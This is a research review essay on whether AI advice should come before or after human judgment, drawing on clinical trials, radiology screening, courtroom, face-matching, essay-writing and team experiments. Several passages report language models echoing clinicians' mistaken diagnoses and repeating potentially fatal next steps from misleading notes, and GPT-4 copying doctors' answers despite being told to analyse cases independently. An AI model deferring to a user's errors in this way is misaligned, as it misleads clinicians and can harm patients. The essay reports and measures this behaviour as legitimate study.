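On an ambulance call, the right moment for advice depends partly on what the crew is doing. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians about each stage of their work. On the way to a patient, crews form a first impression of the case from the dispatcher's details. On the scene, they examine and treat the patient, follow protocols and coordinate with each other, which makes this the most demanding stage. The clinicians worried that AI would add friction to their work and weaken the shared awareness their team depends on.

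A recommendation made while the crew is on the way to the patient could shape their preparations, but the system would have little more than a phone call to base it on. Ten minutes later the system would have measurements from the patient, but the crew would have less attention to spare for its advice. The interviews record what clinicians expect, so they cannot show how crews would perform with such a system.

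Dispatchers make a similar choice about when to commit an ambulance. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 dispatchers in Sweden who often had more patients than ambulances. The dispatchers said they had to choose between sending a distant ambulance at once and waiting for a nearer one that should soon be free. If the distant one needs 18 minutes to arrive and the nearer one needs 8 once free, waiting gets help there sooner only if the nearer one is free within 10 minutes. Sending the distant one also leaves its own area without cover, as would sending many of the 1,519 extra ambulances in Copenhagen.

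Some dispatchers reduced the risk of acting early by keeping the decision reversible. They moved ambulances towards areas with poor cover by giving them planned, less urgent assignments, which they could interrupt if an emergency came in.

Patients with less urgent problems wait in an electronic queue, where their priority reflects their condition when someone last spoke to them. Hill and colleagues call for more support for reassessing these patients during long waits, and for safeguards that preserve dispatchers' judgment when automation is in use. An automatic reminder that nobody has called a patient back for 40 minutes would be simple to build. It would seldom be redundant, because the dispatcher can't know that a patient has got worse unless someone calls again.

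## Whether the AI's opinion comes before or after the clinician's

Clinicians in the trauma experiment who had already answered rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed. An earlier opinion from the AI would reach them before they committed themselves, but they might then adopt its mistakes too. The two orders carry opposite risks:

- In an AI-first workflow, the AI's opinion may anchor the clinician, which helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong.
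- In a human-first workflow, clinicians form an independent opinion that may protect them from the AI's errors, but they may also defend it against correct advice.

Both predictions can hold in the same experiment, so the average score may hardly change with the order even though clinicians make different mistakes in each.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measured the pull of advice long before any of it came from AI. In their standard set-up, the judge-advisor system, a person makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the advisor:

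weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 26%. The pathologist has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to that estimate is 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is about the average in past research.

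People who make their own judgment before seeing advice usually give the advice too little weight. If the person and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, because averaging the two judgments cancels out some of the errors. If the advisor's typical error is half the person's and the errors are still independent, the best weight is 0.8.

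The formula needs a first estimate, which people in an AI-first workflow never give. To compare the two orders, researchers have to assign a separate group of people to each.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The experts' estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's, and their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The experiment shows how AI advice affects experts who have already judged a case, but it did not compare this order with giving the advice first.

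Some estimates got worse with AI assistance, which the average doesn't show. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can mislead treatment. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Only 29 moved from wrong to right with the AI's help. The AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images, so there were many chances for it to mislead experts. Some of the 38 changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since people seldom give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

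### A randomised trial of the two orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine. In an earlier trial, giving doctors an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve their scores on the same written cases, although the chatbot alone had a median score of 92%. For the new trial, the researchers instructed OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

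Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Doctors in the human-first group first answered using conventional resources, such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, read its analysis, and either kept or revised their answers. Doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering.

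Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper reports the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, and reports a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All three are higher than either group's average, but the AI's lead was not statistically significant.

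The 3-point gap between the two orders, in favour of AI-first, was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10. The interval therefore rules out a large advantage for human-first on these cases, but a useful advantage for AI-first remains possible.

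The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would affect a patient, and the difference was statistically significant. The groups did equally well at listing evidence. The most likely explanation is that the AI's answers were usually better than the doctors' own, so anchoring on them helped. But the 8.9-point difference was one of several secondary results, and its confidence interval goes down to 1.1 points.

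The groups also differed in more than order. The comparison of the two analyses appeared automatically in the human-first workflow but was optional in the AI-first one, and in 10% of human-first cases the system failed to show it. Six human-first doctors did not follow the instructions on every case. The researchers assigned whole sessions rather than individuals to each order, and ended up with 43 doctors in one group and 27 in the other.

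Human-first doctors used the advice. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's first attempt, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

Written cases also make the AI look better than it is, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen what to write down. Doctors on a ward have to do that themselves. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory and its results as hypotheses to test in real clinics.

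### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The person running the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the AI's list of diagnoses often resembled the doctor's, even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers therefore took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's lists with diagnoses that human-first doctors had given for the same cases.

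| | AI had not seen a doctor's answers (AI-first) | AI had seen the doctor's answers (human-first) |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses in the AI's list | 3% | 48% |
| All of the doctor's next steps in the AI's list | 24% | 52% |

The AI-first column shows how often the lists matched by coincidence, so most matches in the human-first column probably came from copying. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covered just two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses is still too large to be explained by chance.

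An AI's agreement with a doctor is less informative when the AI copies the doctor. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an independent AI lists the same diagnosis in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right and 20% of those where the doctor is wrong. If the AI agrees, the chance that the doctor is right rises to 91%. If the AI instead copies the doctor half the time, agreement raises the chance to only 79%, even though the doctor sees the same reassuring list.

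GPT-4 was already an old model when the trial came out. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight newer and older models on 61 published case records. Each model analysed a case first without a clinician's notes, then with notes from an expert whose list included the correct diagnosis, and then with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed it. The table shows how the misleading notes changed the share of the model's lists that included the correct diagnosis.

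| Model | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| Average of all 21 versions | −5.4 |

Newer models were much harder to mislead, though 14 of the 21 versions still did significantly worse. The expert's notes raised the average by 20.4 points, partly because they contained the answer and the models copied it. Repeating a correct diagnosis does little for the clinician who made it. Clinicians need the AI most when they have missed the diagnosis, which is also when their notes make its answers worse.

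The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that doctors rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. When Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps fell from 32% to 5%. In three of the newer models, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes.

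A simpler remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's opinion. The software can store the result and reveal it after the clinician has answered, so both judge independently. The AI would still need the clinician's observations first, such as a patient's colour or confusion, because the record may not contain them.

### Doctors thinking aloud and radiologists reading X-rays

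Another experiment with physicians favoured the human-first order. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while diagnosing cases. Some saw the AI's advice together with the clinical information, some saw it after making an initial diagnosis, and some had no AI. Physicians who saw the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least accurate.

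In the recordings, physicians who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons, which may explain the result. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. This runs counter to critics of human-first workflows, who expect diagnosing first to make physicians stubborn. Thinking aloud may have contributed, since a physician who has just explained a diagnosis can see where the AI's reasoning differs. A physician working silently through a queue of patients may not make that comparison.

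An older study did find that radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdicts were more stubborn about their answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts along with the image, and the other eight had to record their own answers first.

When the AI flagged a finding, veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it afterward. Nearly all of the difference came from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists look harder for anything that could kill the animal.

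Human-first radiologists hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful. When AI-first radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the human-first group, while the AI alone reached 94%. The groups differ more clearly when the cases the AI got right are separated from those it got wrong. The next table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, so the answers counted as correct are more reliable.

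| | AI-first accuracy | Human-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict right | 96% | 94% |
| AI verdict wrong | 62% | 66% |

Both predictions together would produce this pattern. The differences are small, and with so few radiologists, the 4-point gap in the second row could easily be chance.

### Software that objects to a normal reading

Breast screening in Germany has mixed the two orders on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in the PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every woman's scans, and each could choose for any given examination whether to use AI-supported software.

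The software had an AI-first feature and a human-first feature. Before the radiologist read the scans, it tagged those the AI rated very unlikely to show cancer as "normal". If the AI rated a scan highly suspicious, the software showed nothing unless the radiologist called the scan normal. It then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this second feature the safety net.

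| Safety net, among 260,739 women with AI support | Women |
|---|---|
| AI considered the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the software objected | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the objection | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The software flags only cases that a radiologist has read as normal, so it avoids the redundancy of many sepsis alerts. It interrupted radiologists for fewer than 1% of the women, and about one flag in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The other radiologist may have spotted some of these 204 cancers anyway, so they can't all be counted as extra detections.

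After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they called back women at a similar rate in both groups. Radiologists decided when to use the software, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. The study also cannot separate the effect of the safety net from that of the normal tags.

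Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag. The tags are meant to shorten reading times, but the difference may also mean that radiologists trust them too much.

The published counts allow a rough check because the AI assessed every scan, including those read without its support. Among scans it considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. Radiologists who saw the tags may have missed a few cancers they would otherwise have found. But the numbers of cancers are tiny, the women were not randomly assigned, and those in the AI group may have had fewer such cancers. Even if the tags did lead radiologists to miss some cancers, the 204 found after they accepted the software's objections suggest that it helped them find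 more than it caused them to miss.

### Defendants, faces and fake videos

Experiments outside medicine can control when the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in an online experiment to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave the right verdict on two cases and the wrong one on the third. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's verdict before giving their own judgment, and the other half gave their own judgment first.

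The table shows the share of people who were right on the third case.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer with the AI's wrong verdict on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's wrong verdict did much better on their first answer than people who had already seen it. Once they saw the verdict, they lost much of that advantage, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

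Of the 74 people in the human-first group, only 10 accepted the AI's wrong verdict. Another 32 were right, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The AI's mistake made these 32 doubt a correct judgment. In a court or a clinic, that kind of doubt could lead to delay or more tests rather than a wrong decision, and a measure that counts only agreement with the AI would not capture it.

On the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the AI-first group got both right in their own judgments, compared with 35.1% of the human-first group. A larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases confirmed that wrong advice did harm but found no significant benefit from right advice. The groups were again almost equal when they answered with the AI's wrong verdicts in view, with 29.5% and 31.3% right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

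Perhaps the AI's opinion should appear only when it differs from the clinician's, as with the German safety net. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in an online experiment with 86 participants. They decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They changed their answer in 44% of those disagreements.

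| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected a correct verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person accepted a wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person made the AI's mistake unprompted | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Showing the AI's opinion only when it disagreed with the person's reduced both kinds of error in response to advice. But when both made the same mistake, no alert appeared and the mistake stood. These shared errors offset much of the gain, and the remaining difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The German safety net also misses errors that the radiologist and the AI share, which is one reason to keep a second radiologist.

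Kokje and colleagues also let people decide whether to see the AI's verdict, which gives people who are confident but mistaken no reason to ask for it. Eighty participants asked for the verdict in 27% of trials and tended to follow it when they did. This made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so they did no better overall than when the verdict was always visible.

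Cooper, Lim and colleagues report in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) that AI advice helped people spot deepfakes, or AI-generated fakes of real people, and that performance was the same whether the advice came with the material or after a first judgment. How much people trusted the AI did matter, and their trust changed as they compared its performance with their expectations.

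In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, an experiment with software that identifies pills, a wrong identification lowered pharmacists' trust about five times as much as a correct one raised it. At that ratio, an AI has to be right about 84% of the time to keep trust steady, although these changes in trust became smaller with experience. An AI that has recently made an obvious mistake may therefore have little influence, whether it gives its opinion before or after the clinician does.

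Where there is no correct answer, order can have a larger effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, with either the customer reviews or an AI summary coming first. They had edited some summaries to be negative or positive, so the summaries often contradicted the reviews. A summary shifted people's attitude towards a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if it came before the reviews, and 0.4 if it came after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position.

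Participants still ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. Clinical studies that ask doctors whether the AI influenced them could therefore underestimate its influence. The experiment measured opinions about products, so it cannot show whether the summaries made anyone's choices better or worse.

### Why the results differ

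The accuracy of the AI explains part of the disagreement. AI-first workflows give more influence to the AI's right and wrong opinions alike, so they are the better choice when:

share of advice that is right × gain from right advice > share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice

In the X-ray study, AI-first radiologists were roughly 2 points more accurate than human-first radiologists when the AI was right and roughly 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held for better and worse AI systems, overall accuracy would be as follows.

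| AI advice is right | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| 67% of the time | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| 80% of the time | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| 95% of the time | 94.3% | 92.6% |

The two orders do equally well when the AI is right two-thirds of the time, which is also the accuracy of the fictitious system in the courtroom experiments. GPT-4 did much better than that on the written cases in the trial by Everett and colleagues, so this calculation would predict an advantage for AI-first. As AI improves, the calculation will favour AI-first more often.

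The choice between AI-first and human-first depends on how harmful the errors are as well as how many there are. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, AI-first prevents 1.9 errors and causes 0.2 for every 100 decisions. Human-first would still be better if the errors that wrong advice causes were more than about nine times as harmful as those that right advice prevents. That could be true if the AI's rare mistakes were missed cancers and most of the errors it prevented involved harmless findings.

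The effort of revising an answer matters too. The veterinary radiologists revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, while people matching faces switched in 44% of disagreements and German radiologists accepted 48% of the safety net's alerts. The veterinary radiologists received verdicts on 33 findings at once and didn't have to respond to any. In the other two studies, the software flagged one specific disagreement and prompted users for a decision. The tasks and the people also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the sepsis trials in which staff had to respond to an alert. A human-first workflow may benefit little from the AI if people are free to ignore it.

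Finally, studies differ in what they measure. An experiment that uses only wrong advice will tend to favour human-first, because it measures the harm of anchoring but not the benefit. If Agudo and colleagues had reported only their third case, judging first would have looked like a clear improvement, although the AI-first group's own judgments were better on the other two cases. Everett and colleagues report averages across right and wrong advice, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but these averages cannot show whether the AI-first doctors would have caught a dangerous mistake. A trial would be a fairer test of the two orders if it reported both the overall averages and the results for wrong advice, and used an AI that had analysed each case before seeing the doctor's answer.

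Even then, the result would apply only to doctors with time to think twice, because a deadline can change which order works better.

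## Early or late AI help when time is short or ample

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial all worked under the same time limit. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both the time limit and when a chatbot became available. People with access from the start tended to do better work when they had 10 minutes and worse work when they had 30.

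### A decision about contaminated water

The 393 participants played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the town's water offered $19 million towards the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and released it from future liabilities. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay explaining why, using seven documents. Some were reliable and relevant, such as a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity. Others were less so, such as an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

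Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of access to a chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could draw only on the seven documents:

- early, for the first third of the time
- throughout
- late, for the last third of the time
- never

In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so the two limits were 50% and 150% of that time.

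An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how far a source could be trusted. It lost a point for each invention, repetition or writing error. The table shows the average scores.

| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
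| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who began alone gained three or four points from the extra 20 minutes, while people who began with the chatbot gained about one.

The effect of when people had access to the chatbot depended significantly on how much time they had. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly, so the advantage of starting alone is only a trend.

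Combining the groups makes the trend look stronger. With 30 minutes, the two groups that began alone scored about 1.2 points higher on average than the two that began with the chatbot, with a standard error of about 0.4. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. But this is a rough calculation from the published averages, and it overstates the evidence if the grouping was chosen because of the pattern of scores.

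If each group's score rises steadily between 10 and 30 minutes, the advantage would switch from early access to no access at about 19 minutes, close to the 20 minutes people took in the pilot. A designer might therefore offer help at once when people have less time than the task normally takes, and let them start alone when they have more. This rule needs testing, because with only two time limits and such uncertain averages, the true crossover could be many minutes away from 19.

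### What people did with the chatbot

Ten minutes is too short for most people to read seven documents closely and write an essay. Participants with early access most often used the chatbot to summarise the documents, which quickly gave them something to write about. Those with late access had the chatbot for only the last 3 minutes and 20 seconds. They added an average of only 0.68 arguments in that time, and 38% reported making little or no use of the chatbot.

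With a 30-minute limit, the late group worked alone for the first 20 minutes, long enough for the average person in the pilot to finish. Many then used the chatbot to check arguments they had already made. This may be why their scores were almost identical to those of people who never had the chatbot.

A lack of material does not explain why people who had the chatbot from the start gained so little from the extra time. Those with continuous access saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in the chatbot's answers during the 30 minutes, more than any other group, but their essays contained only 4.42. A newer model that finds more arguments would not necessarily solve this problem.

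Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's answers. The extra 20 minutes added about 2 such arguments for people who began alone, but only 0.28 for those with early access and 0.07 for those with continuous access. While writing, people with continuous access opened 2.42 different documents on average, compared with 3.63 for people without a chatbot.

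People with access to the chatbot also remembered less after the 30-minute task. Those without it recalled the main ideas of 2.99 of the seven documents, compared with 2.56 in the late group, 2.23 in the early group and 2.03 in the continuous group. Only the difference between continuous access and no access was statistically significant. After the 10-minute task, every group recalled the main ideas of about two documents.

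At most 15% of any group pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Among people with 30 minutes and early or continuous access, the most common use was to check facts or clear up uncertainties. Zhi and colleagues infer that even this careful use can anchor people on the first ideas they see.

Alternatively, people with a good summary may have felt they had done enough and stopped trying. Both explanations predict that people would open fewer documents and come up with fewer new arguments. Paying people for each additional argument might distinguish the two explanations, because payment should restore effort but would help less if the chatbot had already narrowed how people saw the problem.

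### A late check for the other side

Late access had one clear benefit when people had 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues measured how one-sided each essay was by the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. If every argument was either for or against, the averages also show how many arguments were on the side with fewer.

| Chatbot available, 30 minutes | Arguments | Gap between the sides | Arguments for the weaker side |
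|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.5 |
| Late | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.9 |
| Never | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.4 |

The gap was significantly smaller with continuous or late access than with no chatbot. With continuous access, this was mostly because people made fewer arguments overall. People with late access made as many arguments as those without the chatbot, but more than twice as many for the weaker side.

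Eight people in the late group had argued only against the offer before the chatbot became available, then added an average of 2.2 arguments for accepting it. One asked whether the city should accept the money, then added the argument that it would bring immediate financial relief. This is similar to the German safety net for breast screening, where the software flags a disagreement only after the radiologist's reading.

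A more balanced essay does not necessarily lead to a better decision, and the scoring did not assess the decision itself. Essays with more arguments scored higher, so a short essay built on one decisive point would have scored badly. Another language model graded the essays. One of the researchers graded 100 of them by hand and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a particular argument.

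The participants were online workers with no personal stake in the town's water, and GPT-4o was an old model by the time the study appeared. Zhi wants to study higher-stakes work next, such as recruiters' hiring decisions, according to an article by Fu for the University of Chicago. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so people may not notice when using a chatbot at the wrong time has made their work worse. Future studies will therefore need to measure performance directly.

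### Deadlines in simple choices

Earlier experiments on time pressure used problems that took about a minute. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments. In the second, 316 people chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. Everyone had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Half also saw timers, one of which recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien.

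The best medicine earned full marks and a second-best one earned half. The AI would have scored 70% on its own. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Followed a poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, AI-first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, human-first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, AI-first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
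| Timers, human-first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The timers made the AI-first workflow much faster than the human-first one, but they also increased overreliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, with or without timers, so the reversal seen in the essays did not occur here.

Which order is better under time pressure depends on how harmful a delay is. At these speeds, a person in the AI-first group would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, and a person in the human-first group about 22. If 29 patients are waiting and any treatment is better than none, AI-first does more good. If a wrong treatment is dangerous, the extra 14 seconds per patient may be worthwhile.

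The extra time may also help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed poor recommendations. On hard problems with timers, those who followed them more often ("overreliers") were right 55% of the time when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they answered first. The others were about equally accurate in both orders but slower when they had to answer first. Overreliance was fairly stable within the session, so software could in principle identify overreliers early and change the order for them. However, the comparison was exploratory, and none of the participants used such software.

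A deadline can shorten two phases of a human-first workflow, forming an answer and reconsidering it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each phase separately in tasks involving spatial reasoning and estimating quantities. The effect of shortening the first phase depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to reconsider, though they tended to keep their first answer.

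That result helps explain why late access did so little in the 10-minute essay task. People had already started on an argument and had only 3 minutes and 20 seconds to ask questions, read the answers and revise. Some of the time available to act therefore has to be reserved for a second opinion. If a duty officer has 10 minutes to decide on a flood warning and needs 3 to consider the AI's objections, the officer has to finish their own assessment in the first 7.

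In a more recent study of a harder judgment, *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim asked 348 people to evaluate startups with or without a time constraint and with or without a language model. People who used the model considered a broader range of factors in less depth and felt more overloaded, but they did not predict the startups' performance any better. Changing how people think about a problem may therefore leave the quality of their decisions unchanged. The experiment did not vary when people used the model, so it does not test the reversal.

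Timing also affects how much people use advice from an algorithm that outperforms them. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched contestants talk on the television show *Golden Balls* and predicted whether each would cooperate with or betray the other. An algorithm made significantly better predictions than the participants did. Participants relied more on its warnings when the warnings came before the video rather than after it.

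### Advice to teams

Advice can change what team members tell each other as well as what each of them thinks. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with the help of an algorithm. Teams that received the advice earlier made better predictions because they adopted it more readily. They also put less effort into working out together how the clues related to the outcome.

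The second experiment varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made the teams perform worse, because they relied on it more and had reasoned less themselves. A manager who tests such a tool only while it works well would see the gain in accuracy but miss the loss of joint reasoning, which matters when the algorithm starts to fail.

In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) tested a chatbot that gave teams facts but no recommendation. Forty-seven teams of four met by video to rank five new energy drinks by likely profit. Each member had 14 of the 25 relevant facts. Members had 10 minutes to read their facts and 15 minutes to discuss them.

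The chatbot contributed three important facts, two minutes apart, starting either at the beginning of the discussion or halfway through. The researchers controlled the chatbot, so every team got the same three messages. Teams could score up to 12 points, depending on how close their ranking was to the correct one, and a random ranking would score 4 on average. Teams averaged 8.24 points when the facts came in the first half and 6.54 when they came in the second.

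The first paper reports a test statistic that does not match its p-value. *Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports averages of 8.16 and 6.57, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). In the discussion transcripts, teams that received the facts early shared more varied information and discussed it more thoroughly, mainly in the first half.

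Yan and Gurkan think the chatbot set an example that led members to share what they knew too. A simpler explanation is that the early teams had more time to use the facts. They had 11 minutes left after the third message, while the late teams had three and a half. The experiment had no teams without a chatbot and none in which a person supplied the facts, so it cannot show how much the example mattered or whether late facts were better than none.

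Early access also worked better than late access in *Too Late to Prune*, the experiment on creative teams. Judges gave an average rating of 4.88 to submissions from teams that had the assistant while searching for ideas, 4.52 to those from teams that had it while choosing between ideas, and 4.39 to those from teams that never had it. Teams with access throughout did as well as those with early access. The early and late groups asked the assistant a similar number of questions, so the difference in their ratings probably came from when they asked.

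Zhi and colleagues cite a study that seems to suggest the opposite. Qin and others found that writers' ideas were less original when they used a language model throughout than when they used it only in the second half. But Qin and others studied individuals and measured originality, while *Too Late to Prune* rated the creativity of a team's final submission. A model may give several writers the same good idea, which would improve each submission but make them all less original.

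### Do the team results fit the reversal?

The team experiments are consistent with Zhi and colleagues' 10-minute result, in which early access was better. They cannot confirm the reversal, because none compared a short deadline with a long one. Fifteen minutes may have been a tight limit for four people who had to combine 25 facts. If so, the advantage of an early chatbot might shrink in an hour-long meeting.

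The kind of help may matter as much as the time available. In the water case, the chatbot repeated information from documents that everyone could read, so people with enough time could find the arguments themselves. In the energy-drink task, at least two of the four members did not have the facts that the chatbot supplied. Without the chatbot, the team might never have heard those facts, even with extra time.

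A team also has more to work out when the AI gives it facts than when the AI gives it a recommendation. The energy-drink chatbot never suggested a ranking, so members had no conclusion from it to adopt or defend. This could explain why early facts led to more discussion in one experiment while early predictions led to less joint reasoning in the other. An experiment that varied both the length of the meeting and whether the AI supplied facts or a recommendation would test both explanations.

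Advice about how to work together may follow a different pattern. According to Workplace Insight's *Interruptions may actually improve team decision making, claims study* (2017), Colin Fisher of University College London found that teams made better decisions when someone interrupted the task to give them advice than when they received the same advice beforehand. They also valued the interruption more and shared more critical information afterwards. A team may not see why it needs a warning about poor communication until it has communicated poorly, whereas it can use a missing fact about a product from the start.

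### Performance now and understanding later

An early AI answer can improve people's work on the current task but leave them less able to do the next one alone. The weaker recall in the water case and the reduced joint reasoning at INSEAD are signs of this, but neither experiment included a second task without the AI.

Some studies of learning test how people perform without AI after they have used it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely during mathematics practice did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant for part of the set. On the problems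 that everyone did alone, those who had used the assistant performed worse and gave up more readily.

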